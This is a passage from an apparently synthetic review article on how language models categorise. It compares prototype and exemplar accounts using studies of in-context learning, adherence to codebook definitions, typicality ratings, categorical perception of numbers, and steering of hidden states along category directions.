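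These results show that transformers can learn to compare an input with each example individually, and that their training tasks affect how strongly they favor the examples most similar to the input. The results don't establish how strongly a language model, which learns from ordinary text, favors similar examples.

### A separate entry that holds the class

Gao and Gao intervened directly in language models given prompts that paired sentences with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar". They found that about twenty attention heads in the middle layers of Qwen3 4B copy the class of each example, such as pleasant or unpleasant, into the hidden state of the label after it. About ninety heads in later layers match the class of the new sentence against these stored classes and copy the labels of the examples that match.

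Each example therefore has its own entry, as in exemplar theory, but the details of the example seem to matter little. Replacing an example with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping its label, lowered the log-odds of the correct label over the other one by 2.87, which cut the odds by a factor of about 18. Using a different sentence of the same class changed the log-odds by only 0.08.

An exemplar model predicts a larger effect when the replacement is much closer to or much farther from the new sentence than the original was. But 0.08 is an average over many prompts. Replacements that were closer could have raised the log-odds by about as much as others lowered them, so the small average doesn't completely rule out exemplar comparison.

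The model stores each example's class along a single direction in the hidden state, as one number. If the pleasant examples all have similar numbers, comparing the new sentence with their average gives the same answer as comparing it with each of them. The two theories therefore make almost the same predictions at this stage.

The models also failed to learn some categories, such as those based on the third letter of a word, however many examples they were given. No direction in the hidden states represented these categories. When the researchers added the class to the entries themselves, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Xiong and colleagues found similar results with low-variance directions. In both studies, the examples may mainly determine which of its existing distinctions the model applies to the new text.

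Neither theory in its simple form explains why the order of the examples matters, because averages and sums are the same in any order. In Gao and Gao's experiments, reordering the examples changed the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the prompts. The heads that read the entries favour recent examples, and about two dozen other heads push against the most recent label. Han and colleagues also say that kernel regression can't explain the effect of order.

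### Learning the exceptions

Exceptions can distinguish the theories more clearly, because the nearest-centre rule must misclassify at least one item when no flat boundary separates two categories. In one such task, Smith and Minda used 14 items with six features each. The prototype formula fitted people's choices better for the first five blocks of 56 trials, and the exemplar formula fitted better after that.

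Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, repeated Smith and Minda's task with a small transformer. They first asked the language model Claude 2 to write roughly 10,000 realistic tasks, such as sorting foods into healthy and unhealthy by their sodium, fat and protein. They trained the transformer on these tasks and then fixed its weights, so that on Smith and Minda's task it could learn only from the examples in its input.

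The exemplar formula fitted the transformer better from the second block onwards, and its advantage grew with practice. Both formulas fitted a transformer trained on artificial tasks with flat boundaries about equally well, and it showed no such trend. Training on realistic tasks, some of which had no flat boundary, may therefore have led the first transformer to rely more on individual examples. Claude 2 also did Smith and Minda's task, and its choices were entirely exemplar-based after the second block.

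Keeping every example isn't enough to learn exceptions, because the kernel must also be narrow. Suppose most members of category A have at most one of six features, most members of B have at least five, and A has one exceptional member with five features. The exception matches itself exactly. It differs from one member of B on one feature, from five on two features and from another on four. The other members of A each differ from it on at least four. The summed similarities then depend on how much each difference reduces similarity:

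| Similarity remaining after each difference | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B | Label given to the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.40 | A |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.81 | B |

With the wider kernel in the second row, the exemplar formula gives the same wrong answer as the prototype formula. An exemplar learner with a kernel as wide as Xiong and colleagues' could therefore also classify exceptions poorly.

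A better fit to the exemplar formula doesn't prove that the transformers compared every example. The prototype formula can't match a learner that gets all 14 items right, but such a learner could be using a prototype for most items and memorising the exceptions. Each fit also used little data. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), a follow-up, explains that the researchers fitted the formulas to how often the learner put each item in category 1 within a block. With 14 items in 56 trials, each item appears only about four times.

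Repetition probably also favoured exemplar behaviour, because a transformer can find an earlier appearance of the same item and copy its label. Each item appears about 44 times in the full task's 616 trials. Xiong and colleagues instead asked models to label new sentences, using categories that a flat boundary could separate. The two studies could therefore reach different conclusions even if their models used the same mechanism.

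### Experiments that could separate the accounts

A useful variant of Xiong and colleagues' task would label a sentence 1 if it is far from the middle in either direction and 0 if it is near the middle. The two classes would have almost the same average, so a model that compared the sentences' original hidden states with one average per class would do little better than chance. An exemplar model with a suitable kernel could succeed. A language model that succeeded would have to be doing something other than matching one average per class. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might not be able to learn the category by any method.

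Researchers could also replace the examples of a class with others that have the same average but are much closer to the new text. A prototype model should give the same answer, while an exemplar model should become more likely to choose that class. To try this with real sentences, they would have to match the averages of hidden states computed outside the prompt.

A version of Gao and Gao's replacement experiment could test three accounts. Researchers would replace an example with another of the same class that is closer to the new sentence by a known amount. If the model averages the examples, the same shift should have the same effect whether the original example was near the new sentence or far from it. If the model compares the new sentence with each example using a narrow kernel, the effect should be much larger when the original example was already near. If only the class matters,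 the replacement should have almost no effect in either case.

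## Given a definition, does a model apply it or fall back on its own notion of the category?

A prompt can define its categories instead of giving examples of them. Suppose a researcher tells a model that a protest must be peaceful, then asks it to label a report of a march that turned violent. The model might apply that definition, or it might rely on a notion of protest from its training that includes violent marches.

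Researchers can test whether a model applies a given definition by changing the definition and keeping the label name. If it does, its labels should change wherever the new wording requires it, whereas few should change if it relies on a fixed notion tied to the name. In most experiments, changing the definition has altered many labels, but often not in the way the new definition requires.

### One word, several definitions

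Political scientists write codebooks, which are instructions for the people who label their texts. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) compares four codebooks that define "protest" differently. One requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. Another requires a large number of people and counts riots. A report of young people smashing shop windows could therefore get different labels under different codebooks, and both labels would be correct.

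Halterman and Keith argue that human annotators given only the word "protest" would ask whether violent events count, while a model can return plausible labels without flagging the ambiguity. They explain why definitions matter, but they ran no language model and so didn't test whether models use them.

### Moving definitions between labels

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and three smaller models on four datasets. In one dataset, the model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tried all six ways of matching the three definitions to the three labels, five of which are wrong. They scored the answers against the original labels using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

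GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and averaged 0.74 with the wrong ones. A model that applied the wrong definitions perfectly would have averaged about −0.2, so GPT-4 mostly kept the original meanings of the labels. The −0.2 figure assumes that the three labels are equally common. Swapping two definitions then leaves a third of such a model's answers matching the original labels, for a score of 0, and moving all three leaves no matches, for a score of −0.5. There are three arrangements of the first type and two of the second, so the average is (3 × 0 − 2 × 0.5)/5 = −0.2. GPT-4 also did slightly better with no definitions (0.86) than with the experts' definitions (0.80), although the experts' definitions helped a little on posts about mental health.

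When the researchers rewrote the definitions to be wrong, for example by defining a contradiction as a sentence that must be true, LLaMA-3's score fell from 0.36 to 0.08. The model may have applied some of the wrong definitions, or they may have confused it. GPT-4 detected the conflict and declined to answer.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separate these possibilities by recording which label the model gives instead. They moved every definition in a codebook to a different label, along with its clarifications and examples. They did this in ten different ways for each of three datasets and tested Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 1,000 texts from each:

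| Texts | Label with the matching definition | Original label | Another label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 32% | 1% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 65% | 1% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

Mistral-7B kept the original label more often than it followed the definition, but it didn't ignore the definitions. When the prompt gave only the label names, its F1 scores on these datasets were about 0.65, 0.44 and 0.39. For the Pakistani reports, the fall from 0.44 to 21% is probably too large to come only from the difference between F1 and the share of correct labels. The moved definitions seem to have disrupted the model's usual labelling without getting it to follow them consistently.

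Further training on human-labelled texts made two models keep the original labels 5 to 29 percentage points more often across three datasets. The share of answers that followed the moved definitions rose reliably in only one of the six model-dataset pairs, by 2 points. A model can therefore become more accurate on a codebook's categories without getting better at applying the codebook.

The label names also affect the answers. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, replaced the names in the codebook for Pakistani violence with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1" but kept the definitions. Mistral-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model both became less accurate, so neither had been working entirely from the definitions.

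### Examples with the wrong labels

Solved examples can also conflict with a label's usual meaning. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) reversed the labels in examples given to models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so that positive reviews were labeled "NEG" and negative ones "POS". With eight such examples, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model followed the reversed labels on 53% of film-review sentences, close to chance.

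Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't learn reversed meanings, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate is always zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which no answer can do. The 53% figure is more informative, and it may not be the limit. One reversed example lowered the model's sentiment accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the examples' influence was still growing.

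Mishra and colleagues combined moved definitions with the labelled examples most similar to each new text. When the examples kept their original labels, Mistral-7B's F1 score for following the moved definitions was 0.02 to 0.03. When the examples' labels moved too, the score was 0.49 to 0.70. The model could use the new labels, but it may have been copying them from similar examples instead of applying the definitions. On two of the datasets, a simple vote among the same examples with their original labels gave 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples brought.

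### Changing what a category includes

Moving a definition to another label tests the link between a name and a category, but it doesn't change what the category includes. A model could recognise protests by comparing reports with a stored prototype, then check which label the prompt attaches to that description. It would follow the moved definitions perfectly while still matching prototypes. Changing what the category includes is a better test of whether the model can depart from its own notion of the category.

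Halterman and Keith (2024) used an artificial rule to test whether models apply a given definition. They added a note to a category saying that it does not apply to documents about elephants, and added a sentence supporting elephants to some documents. A model should reject the label only when both the note and the elephant sentence are present. Mistral-7B and the Llama model did poorly when they had to get all four combinations of note and sentence right. Mistral-7B also missed a real exclusion: the manifesto codebook excludes education from its welfare category, but the model offered the welfare label, with education as an alternative, for a sentence supporting education funding.

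*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested more natural changes to definitions. The study asked nine models to detect toxic or hateful messages in five datasets, sometimes giving them a definition written for another dataset. Some definitions covered only attacks on people's identity, such as their race or religion. Others were broad enough to include rude comments or sarcasm.

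The borrowed definitions changed 9% to 23% of the labels that the models gave without a definition, and the changes went in the right direction. Narrow definitions led the models to flag too few messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones led them to flag too many, by 9 to 13 points.

Casanova and colleagues describe the models as faithfully following the borrowed definitions, but nobody relabelled the messages under those definitions, so we don't know how many labels should have changed. A model that changes 23% of the labels may be applying a narrow definition almost completely if that definition should change 25%, but it is mostly falling back on something else if the definition should change 60%. Accuracy against the original human labels was 82.0% with the right definition and between 76.4% and 82.6% with the borrowed ones, but this doesn't show whether the models applied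 the borrowed definitions, because different definitions of toxicity may agree on most messages.

### First answers that resist correction

If models rely on their own notion of toxicity, extra instructions should often fail to correct their mistakes. Casanova and colleagues retested models on messages they had mislabelled without a definition, this time giving them definitions, examples or both. On average, the new prompts corrected 34.8% of the errors. They corrected 52% when the model had reported moderate confidence in its first answer, but only 21% when it had reported more than 90% confidence.

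The 34.8% average includes prompts with the borrowed definitions, so it doesn't measure how well good instructions work. There are also only two labels, so any change to a wrong answer corrects it. One narrow definition corrected 74% of Mistral-Small-24B's errors, but it also made 21% of the model's correct answers wrong.

A separate experiment with six of the models used only appropriate help. The researchers first added labelled examples, then the dataset's own definition, and finally asked the model to reconsider. The cumulative share of errors corrected was 7.5% after the first step, 16.3% after the second and 18.7% after the third. Among errors made with high confidence, the three steps corrected only 8.5%. The models could see their previous answers, so some of the resistance to correction may have come from a tendency to repeat them. The human labels for some of the "errors" may also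 be debatable.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to describe the category in its own words and measured how similar the description was to the dataset's definition. Models with more similar descriptions tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. When the prompt included the definition, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer statistically reliable. We would expect this if a definition partly makes up for a model's mismatched notion of the category, although the study didn't change any model's notion to see whether its accuracy changed too.

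### When the codebook makes a difference

The best evidence that models can apply definitions comes from unfamiliar categories. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts. One is for deciding whether a chat message contains a promise. The other two are for judging how many steps of strategic reasoning a message shows, on a numbered scale. These are GPT 5.4's rates of agreement with human annotators:

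| Task | One-line instructions | Full codebook text | Codebook text and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Strategic reasoning, voting game | 47% | 81% | 84% |
| Strategic reasoning, coordination games | 50% | 81% | 82% |

For strategic reasoning, the codebook text raised agreement by more than 30 points. The model must have been using the text, because the labels are just numbers and it could infer little from them about where one level ends and the next begins. For promises, the same kind of text made almost no difference, and nearly all the improvement came from the examples.

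The 82% to 88% agreement when the model was given the full codebook shows that the codebook works well as a prompt, but not that the model would follow a definition that conflicted with its own notion of the category. The other three models ranged from 68% to 87%. Çelebi and Penczynski didn't alter the definitions, so a model whose own notion of a promise resembled the codebook's would do well whether or not it applied the definition. They also kept only messages on which two annotators agreed, which probably removed many of the borderline cases where a definition matters most.

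Newer models also seem to benefit more from clearer definitions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people and 13 models relabelled texts using a codebook with clearer definitions and more explicit exclusions. Agreement between the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people than before, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral-7B and another seven-billion-parameter model got worse. Mistral-7B's failure to follow moved definitions may therefore be more typical of small, older models than of language models in general.

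Larger models have not always been better at applying a given definition. In a task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for instance by setting π to 462, and the model must give its first digit. In more than half of the model families, the smallest model did better than chance but the largest did not. In a smaller version of Mishra and colleagues' experiment, with 200 texts per dataset, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 followed moved definitions 24.5% of the time on each of two datasets, more often than Mistral-7B, but never on party manifestos. It also kept the original label more often than Mistral-7B on all three datasets.

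These experiments with changed definitions used models from 2024 or earlier. GPT 5.4's results on strategic reasoning suggest that current models may follow unusual definitions much more often, but testing this directly would require giving them definitions that conflict with what familiar names usually mean.

### What the model might be falling back on

Suppose a model labels a violent march "protest" even though the prompt's definition excludes violence. It may have compared the march with a prototype of protests, or with many individual protests from its training. It may also have applied a learned rule, such as counting any crowd that makes a political demand as a protest. Or the word "protesters" in the report may have raised the logit of "protest". Word association of this kind probably explains an error in Halterman and Keith's 2024 study, where Mistral-7B gave the label "RALLY" to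 a report that contained the word "rally" but fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

All four explanations predict that a new definition will sometimes fail to change a model's labels. They can also all explain why confident errors are less likely to change, since a strong preference for one label is harder to overturn, whatever produced it. Even a model that always applied the new definition might be using prototypes, because it might build a new summary vector from the definition. The experiments measure labels, not hidden states, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

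Researchers could test whether a text's distance from the class centres predicts which labels stay the same when the definition changes. They could put the text before the definition in the prompt. Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the text's hidden states would be the same under every definition. They could then compute the class centres from other texts at the same layer and position, change the definition, and record which labels change.

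If the model falls back on prototypes, reports of violent marches close to the centre of "protest" should keep that label despite the new definition more often than those near the boundary with "riot". A report can be closer to the centre of "protest" than to the centre of "riot", yet have several riots as its nearest neighbours and never use the word "protest". For such a report, prototype matching predicts that the model will tend to keep the "protest" label, while exemplar matching with a narrow kernel and word association both predict that the label will change easily. If the prototype predictions held, they would show that the class centres predict the model's choices, but not that they cause them.

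## Do models share the human sense of typical and atypical members?

People put robins and penguins in the same category but judge the robin to be the better example. A model that compared items with a prototype could make the same distinction, because some members would be closer to the prototype than others. In the largest study of this question, models' vectors grouped items much as people do but barely reflected which members people find typical. However, the study mainly measured typicality by how similar items are to their category's name, and other measures show more agreement between models and people.

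### Good groups, weak typicality

Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The items, which have human typicality ratings, come from Rosch's 1973 and 1975 experiments and McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 study.

The researchers first checked whether the human categories emerge from the models' vectors without any labels. They used k-means, a method that places a chosen number of centres among the items, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. They told k-means how many categories there were but not what they were. They then compared its clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information:

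score = (shared information − amount expected by chance) / (maximum possible − amount expected by chance)

A score of 1 means the two groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. Ten equally large categories contain about 3.3 bits of information. If the clusters share 1.9 bits with the categories and chance would give 0.2, the score is (1.9 − 0.2)/(3.3 − 0.2), or about 0.55.

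The average score was about 0.45 for vectors from the input table and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model trained to fill in missing words, reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters. The averages are hard to reconcile with a table in the paper's appendix that lists scores below 0.15 for Mistral-7B and 13 Qwen models.

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues compared people's ratings with each item's cosine similarity to its category's name. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are some of the results for vectors from the input table:

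| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Most models had correlations below 0.2, and a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ranks. BERT's 0.38, which the paper highlights, comes from the smallest dataset. Word2Vec, an older word-vector method like FastText, scored higher than nearly all the language models.

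A model can group items well and still get typicality wrong, because k-means assigns each item to the nearest centre, however near or far that is. Suppose the bird and vehicle centres are 10 apart and every bird is within 3 of the bird centre. All the birds end up in the right cluster, even if the penguin is closest to the centre and the robin is farthest.

### What the weak correlations rule out

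These results come from the input table, the stage of processing farthest from the model's answer. There, "robin" has the same vector in every sentence, and the output layer never uses that vector directly to choose a label. Many items also consist of several tokens, whose vectors the researchers averaged. Items average 2.2 tokens in Llama models and 1.65 in both BERT and Gemma models. Most Gemma models did much worse than BERT, so token count alone doesn't explain BERT's advantage.

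Shani and colleagues also tested each model at the layer where its clusters best matched the human categories, using sentences such as "This is a robin." BERT's correlations fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03 on the three datasets, and most other models' correlations remained weak. The researchers suggest that the layers that separate categories best lose information about typicality. This is plausible, since full neural collapse would remove differences in typicality. But this test covered only one layer per model, and another layer might reflect typicality better.

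The study is also unclear about which prototype it tested. The text describes similarity to the category's name, but the table captions describe similarity to the centre of the item's cluster. If the text is right, the results count against a prototype made from the word "bird" and leave open whether typical birds lie near the average of all birds. If the captions are right, the results count against the average as well, at least at the layers tested.

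The correlations may also be low because they mix categories. The tables mark correlations as statistically significant from roughly 0.28 with 48 items and 0.083 with 552. These are the thresholds for a single correlation across all the items in a dataset, so the researchers seem to have pooled the categories. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Item | Human rating (6 is most typical) | Similarity to category name |
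|---|---|---|
| Robin | 6 | 0.30 |
| Gull | 4 | 0.20 |
| Penguin | 2 | 0.10 |
| Car | 5 | 0.60 |
| Tram | 3 | 0.50 |
| Lift | 1 | 0.40 |

The similarities rank both the birds and the vehicles in the same order as people do, but the correlation across all six items is only 0.2. The vehicles have higher similarities overall, perhaps because "vehicle" and "car" appear in the same kinds of sentences more often than "bird" and "robin" do. A fairer test would calculate the correlation within each category, at several layers, using the average of the other members as the prototype.

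Shani and colleagues conclude more broadly that models compress categories more efficiently than people do and lose nuance as a result. Their efficiency measure gives better scores to groupings with less spread around each centre. But human categories have no vectors of their own, so the researchers have to measure their spread in a model's vectors, and k-means is designed to minimise spread in those same vectors. Its clusters would therefore tend to have less spread than the human categories even if the model represented typicality perfectly.

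### Asking models for typical members

Researchers can also ask a model how typical an item is, or see which members of a category it names. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts. In 2021, Misra and colleagues tested models on sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with human ratings. In 2024, Heyman and Heyman found that ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64.

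ChatGPT's hidden states must contain some information about typicality, since it computes its ratings from them. Cosine similarity to the category's name may be a poor way to extract that information. The comparison isn't exact, because Shani and colleagues couldn't test closed models such as ChatGPT. A chatbot might also give human-like ratings without a prototype, by drawing on what people have written about typical birds.

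Pedrotti and colleagues instead asked 365 Italian speakers and eight models to list kinds of dog, glass, fir and 184 other everyday things. They ranked people's answers by availability, a score that is higher when more people give an answer and when they list it earlier. They used the same score for the models' answers, after removing expressions that never appear in a large collection of Italian text.

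The best model, Nemo-12B, shared 24% of its five most available answers with people, and the others shared 10% to 21%. Nemo did much better on dogs, matching three of people's top five. People's were the Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever, and Nemo's were the German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, Labrador and Siberian husky. For parts of the body, Nemo's overlap was only 16%.

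Two groups of Italians would also differ in their top five, but the study doesn't report by how much, so these figures have no human benchmark. The study also counted singular and plural forms as different answers, which may have lowered the overlap slightly. However, some errors were real. Llama 3.1 70B extended familiar names into names of trees that don't exist, such as "red California fir", and 18% of its answers never appeared in the text collection.

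The models did somewhat better when they only had to recognise the typical member. The researchers put people's most and least available answers for each category into sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". A model passed if it assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the more available answer, so guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.1 70B passed for 73% of the categories with up to five common answers but 61% of those with more than ten. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 47% when the two answers were close in availability and 61% when they were far apart.

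Part of this success may come from word frequency. "Labrador" is more common than the name of a rare breed, so sentences containing it tend to be more probable. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only the probability of "dog" after "A Labrador is a type of" with its probability after the same phrase naming the rarer breed.

### Between possible and impossible

People's judgements about events also come in degrees, and the evidence on events involves class centres. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied four categories of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (chilling it with snow), impossible (chilling it with fire) and inconceivable (chilling it with yesterday).

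For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences and subtracted the hidden state at the full stop of one sentence from that of the other. They averaged these differences to get a vector v. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v runs from one class centre to the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

To decide which of two new sentences described, say, the more probable event, they calculated v·h for each and chose the higher value. This is a comparison of distances to the two centres, because

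|h − μ₋|² − |h − μ₊|² = 2v·h + a constant

In models with at least two billion parameters, the method generally worked at least as well as comparing the sentences' probabilities. It also worked on sentences designed to mislead, such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", whose words are related even though the event makes no sense.

The positions of sentences along these vectors also predicted how people divided their answers among the categories. People disagreed more about sentences that lay between the clusters, much as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students disagreed about bookends. Relative distance to class centres therefore reflects some of the gradation in human judgements. The reason may be simpler than similarity to a prototype, because Lepori and colleagues found that some of the vectors also track how likely people think an event is, or how easily they can picture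 it.

Typicality scores taken from a classifier's confidence can favour extreme members over average ones, because relative distance isn't the same as typicality. Suppose the centres of impossible and probable events are at −2 and 2 on a line. The prototype account makes an event at 2 the most typical probable event, because it is exactly at the centre. An event at 5 is less typical, because it is 3 away from that centre. But a classifier based on relative distance would be more confident about the event at 5, because the difference between its squared distances to the two centres is 49 − 9 = 40, compared with 16 − 0 = 16 for the event at 2.

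### Averages and ideals

People's best examples can also differ from the average by leaning toward what they consider ideal. In experiments by Bear and colleagues, published in 2020, people estimated on average that 33% of high-school students cheat on exams and said the ideal was about 2%. When asked for the first number that came to mind, they gave 19.5% on average. Earlier work by Bear and Knobe found that people's sense of what is normal or prototypical likewise combines what is common with what is good.

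Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, repeated these experiments with GPT-4, asking it for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind for 36 quantities, such as hours of television a day. For 24 of them, the first number differed from GPT-4's own average in the direction of its ideal.

This result is weak because GPT-4 answered most of the questions with a number near 3, whatever the quantity. For calories a day, its first numbers averaged 3.7. The ideal was usually lower than the average, so a small number tended to fall on the ideal side. Answering 3 every time would have put 26 of the 36 answers on that side, more than GPT-4's actual answers did.

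A second experiment used Bear and Knobe's short descriptions of members of eight categories, including a 30-year-old teacher who knows the material but is boring to listen to. GPT-4 rated how average, how ideal and how prototypical each member was. In 39 of 46 cases, the prototypicality rating differed from the averageness rating in the same direction as the idealness rating did. But across categories, GPT-4 rated members higher for prototypicality than for averageness, and usually rated them higher for idealness than for averageness too. For salads, the mean ratings were 4.5 for both average and ideal but 5.4 for prototypical. A general tendency to give higher ratings when asked about prototypes could therefore account for some of the 39 cases.

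The best evidence comes from an invented hobby, "glubbing", which GPT-4 had no prior information about. Each prompt listed how many hours 100 people spent on it, with a mean of about 45. Some prompts described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it, while others described it as unhealthy and gave better grades to people who did less. When Sivaprasad and colleagues asked for the average, GPT-4 stayed close to the true value. When they asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers averaged 46.7 for the healthy hobby and 36.5 for the unhealthy one. The answers did not shift significantly when they left out the grades or assigned them at random.

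A model that averaged the examples would have answered about 45 in both versions, and a model that recalled one example at random would have answered about 45 on average. The examples had the same distribution in both versions, so the shift must come from the prompt's description of their value. If GPT-4 has a prototype of glubbing, it isn't simply the average, at least for this kind of question. An exemplar account would have to give more weight to the examples with good grades.

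GPT-4's shifts didn't always match people's. Across the quantities in the first experiment, the sizes of its shifts had a correlation of −0.02 with people's. For the prototype ratings, the correlation was 0.33.

### A gap between 9 and 10

Categories can also affect the distances between items. In people, this is called categorical perception. For example, two speech sounds from different categories are easier to tell apart than two equally different sounds from the same category. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for a similar effect between one-digit and two-digit numbers in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters.

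Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's hidden states over four sentences, and measured the distances between the results. Two formulas competed to predict the order of these distances:

continuous: distance between x and y = |log x − log y|

with a boundary: the same, plus 1 if only one of the numbers is below 10

The second formula fitted better at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models. It improved the rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 at the boundary of 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 at 100. A made-up boundary at 15 didn't improve the fit.

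The gap between 9 and 10 is smaller than the second formula implies. Adding 1 makes them more than ten times as far apart as on the log scale, but the measured step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average step between other neighbouring numbers. Rank correlation compares only the order of the distances, so a formula can fit well even if it exaggerates the gap.

Distance to a prototype doesn't by itself predict a gap between categories. If numbers are evenly spaced on a line and the prototypes are at 5 and 14, the boundary is at 9.5. A nearest-prototype rule labels 9 and 10 differently, but they are as far apart as 8 and 9, because the rule uses the items' positions without changing them. A gap requires something else that pushes the two groups apart, such as training that pulls members towards their class centres or a feature that all members of one group share.

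The shared feature here is probably the way the numbers are written. A feature that is 0 for one-digit numbers and 1 for two-digit numbers would add distance between 9 and 10 but none between 8 and 9. Four of the models also use an extra token for two-digit numbers, although the Llama models showed the effect while using one token for either kind of number. Cacioli found no gap in any model for temperatures, where the digits don't change in the same way at the boundary between "hot" and "cold". However, that boundary is vague, so a category with a sharper definition would be a better test of whether meaning alone can create a gap.

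The gap also doesn't depend on the model being able to name the categories. When Cacioli asked the models whether numbers had one digit or two, Gemma's answers switched sharply at 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12, but the other instruction-trained models showed no clear switch. In one of these, Phi-3.5-mini, crossing the boundary explained 27% of the variation in distances beyond what the log scale explained, the largest share of any model. Its hidden states separated the two groups, but its answers stayed close to even between the two options for every number.

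## Do category vectors cause the label, or only accompany it?

A probe fitted to Phi-3.5-mini's hidden states could have sorted one-digit numbers from two-digit ones well without the model using the difference much in its answers. To find out whether a model uses a category vector, researchers have to change the vector, or move a hidden state relative to it, and check whether the label changes.

Moving hidden states along the line between two class centres often changes a model's answers. But this would happen whether the model compares distances to the centres or only measures how far a hidden state lies in that direction. Even PRISM, a language model with built-in prototypes, doesn't choose its output by finding the closest prototype.

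### A push along the line between the centres

Suppose hidden states have two numbers, the centre of negative reviews is (0, 0) and the centre of positive reviews is (4, 0). A researcher takes a review at (1, 1) and pushes its hidden state by 2, first along the line between the centres and then, as a control, at right angles to it:

| Push | New position | Squared distance to negative centre | Squared distance to positive centre | Nearest centre |
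|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 10 | Negative |
| Along the line | (3, 1) | 10 | 2 | Positive |
| At right angles | (1, 3) | 10 | 18 | Negative |

If the model chooses the nearest centre, only the first push flips the label. If it instead ignores the first number and labels a review positive when the second number is above 2, only the control flips the label. A probe that used the first number could be equally accurate in both cases.

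The nearest-centre rule also predicts how large a push each review needs to change its label. The boundary is halfway between the centres, at 2 on the first number, so the review at (1, 1) should flip after a push of just over 1, and a review at (−1, 1) after just over 3. If they flip only after pushes of 2 and 4, the model uses the same direction as the nearest-centre rule but has its boundary at 3.

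A random push is a weak control in real models because their hidden states have thousands of dimensions. In 4,000 dimensions, a random push of length 2 typically moves a hidden state only about 0.03 along any particular line, so it will rarely affect anything the model uses. A stronger control is a push of the same length in the direction from one category's centre to another's, using categories unrelated to the label, such as past-tense and present-tense sentences.

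### Moving an item past the centre

A flipped label shows that the direction affects the label, but not that the model computes distances. In the example, a model that checks only whether the first number is above 2 gives the same label as the nearest-centre rule for every hidden state. The difference between the two squared distances is 8 times the first number, minus 16, so comparing them is the same check.

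Some other distance rules do behave differently once the hidden state has moved past the positive centre. These are the scores that three rules would give to hidden states on the line through the two centres:

| Position on the line | Direction only (position minus 2) | Distance to negative centre minus distance to positive centre | Similarity to positive centre alone, exp(−distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
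| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 4 (positive centre) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 0.0003 |

A model that uses only direction becomes more confident with every step. If it instead compares ordinary distances to the two centres, its confidence stops rising at the positive centre. If it checks whether an item is similar enough to a single prototype, its confidence falls beyond that prototype. The test is therefore most useful for yes-or-no questions about one category, such as whether something is a bird. It can't distinguish using a direction from comparing squared distances to two centres, because both scores keep growing.

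The effects of large pushes are hard to interpret. Most language models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before the next layer uses it, so confidence could level off even in a model that uses only direction. A hidden state far from any that real text produces might also lower confidence by disrupting the model. Researchers would need to check that equally long pushes in other directions don't change the answer.

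### Making false statements look true

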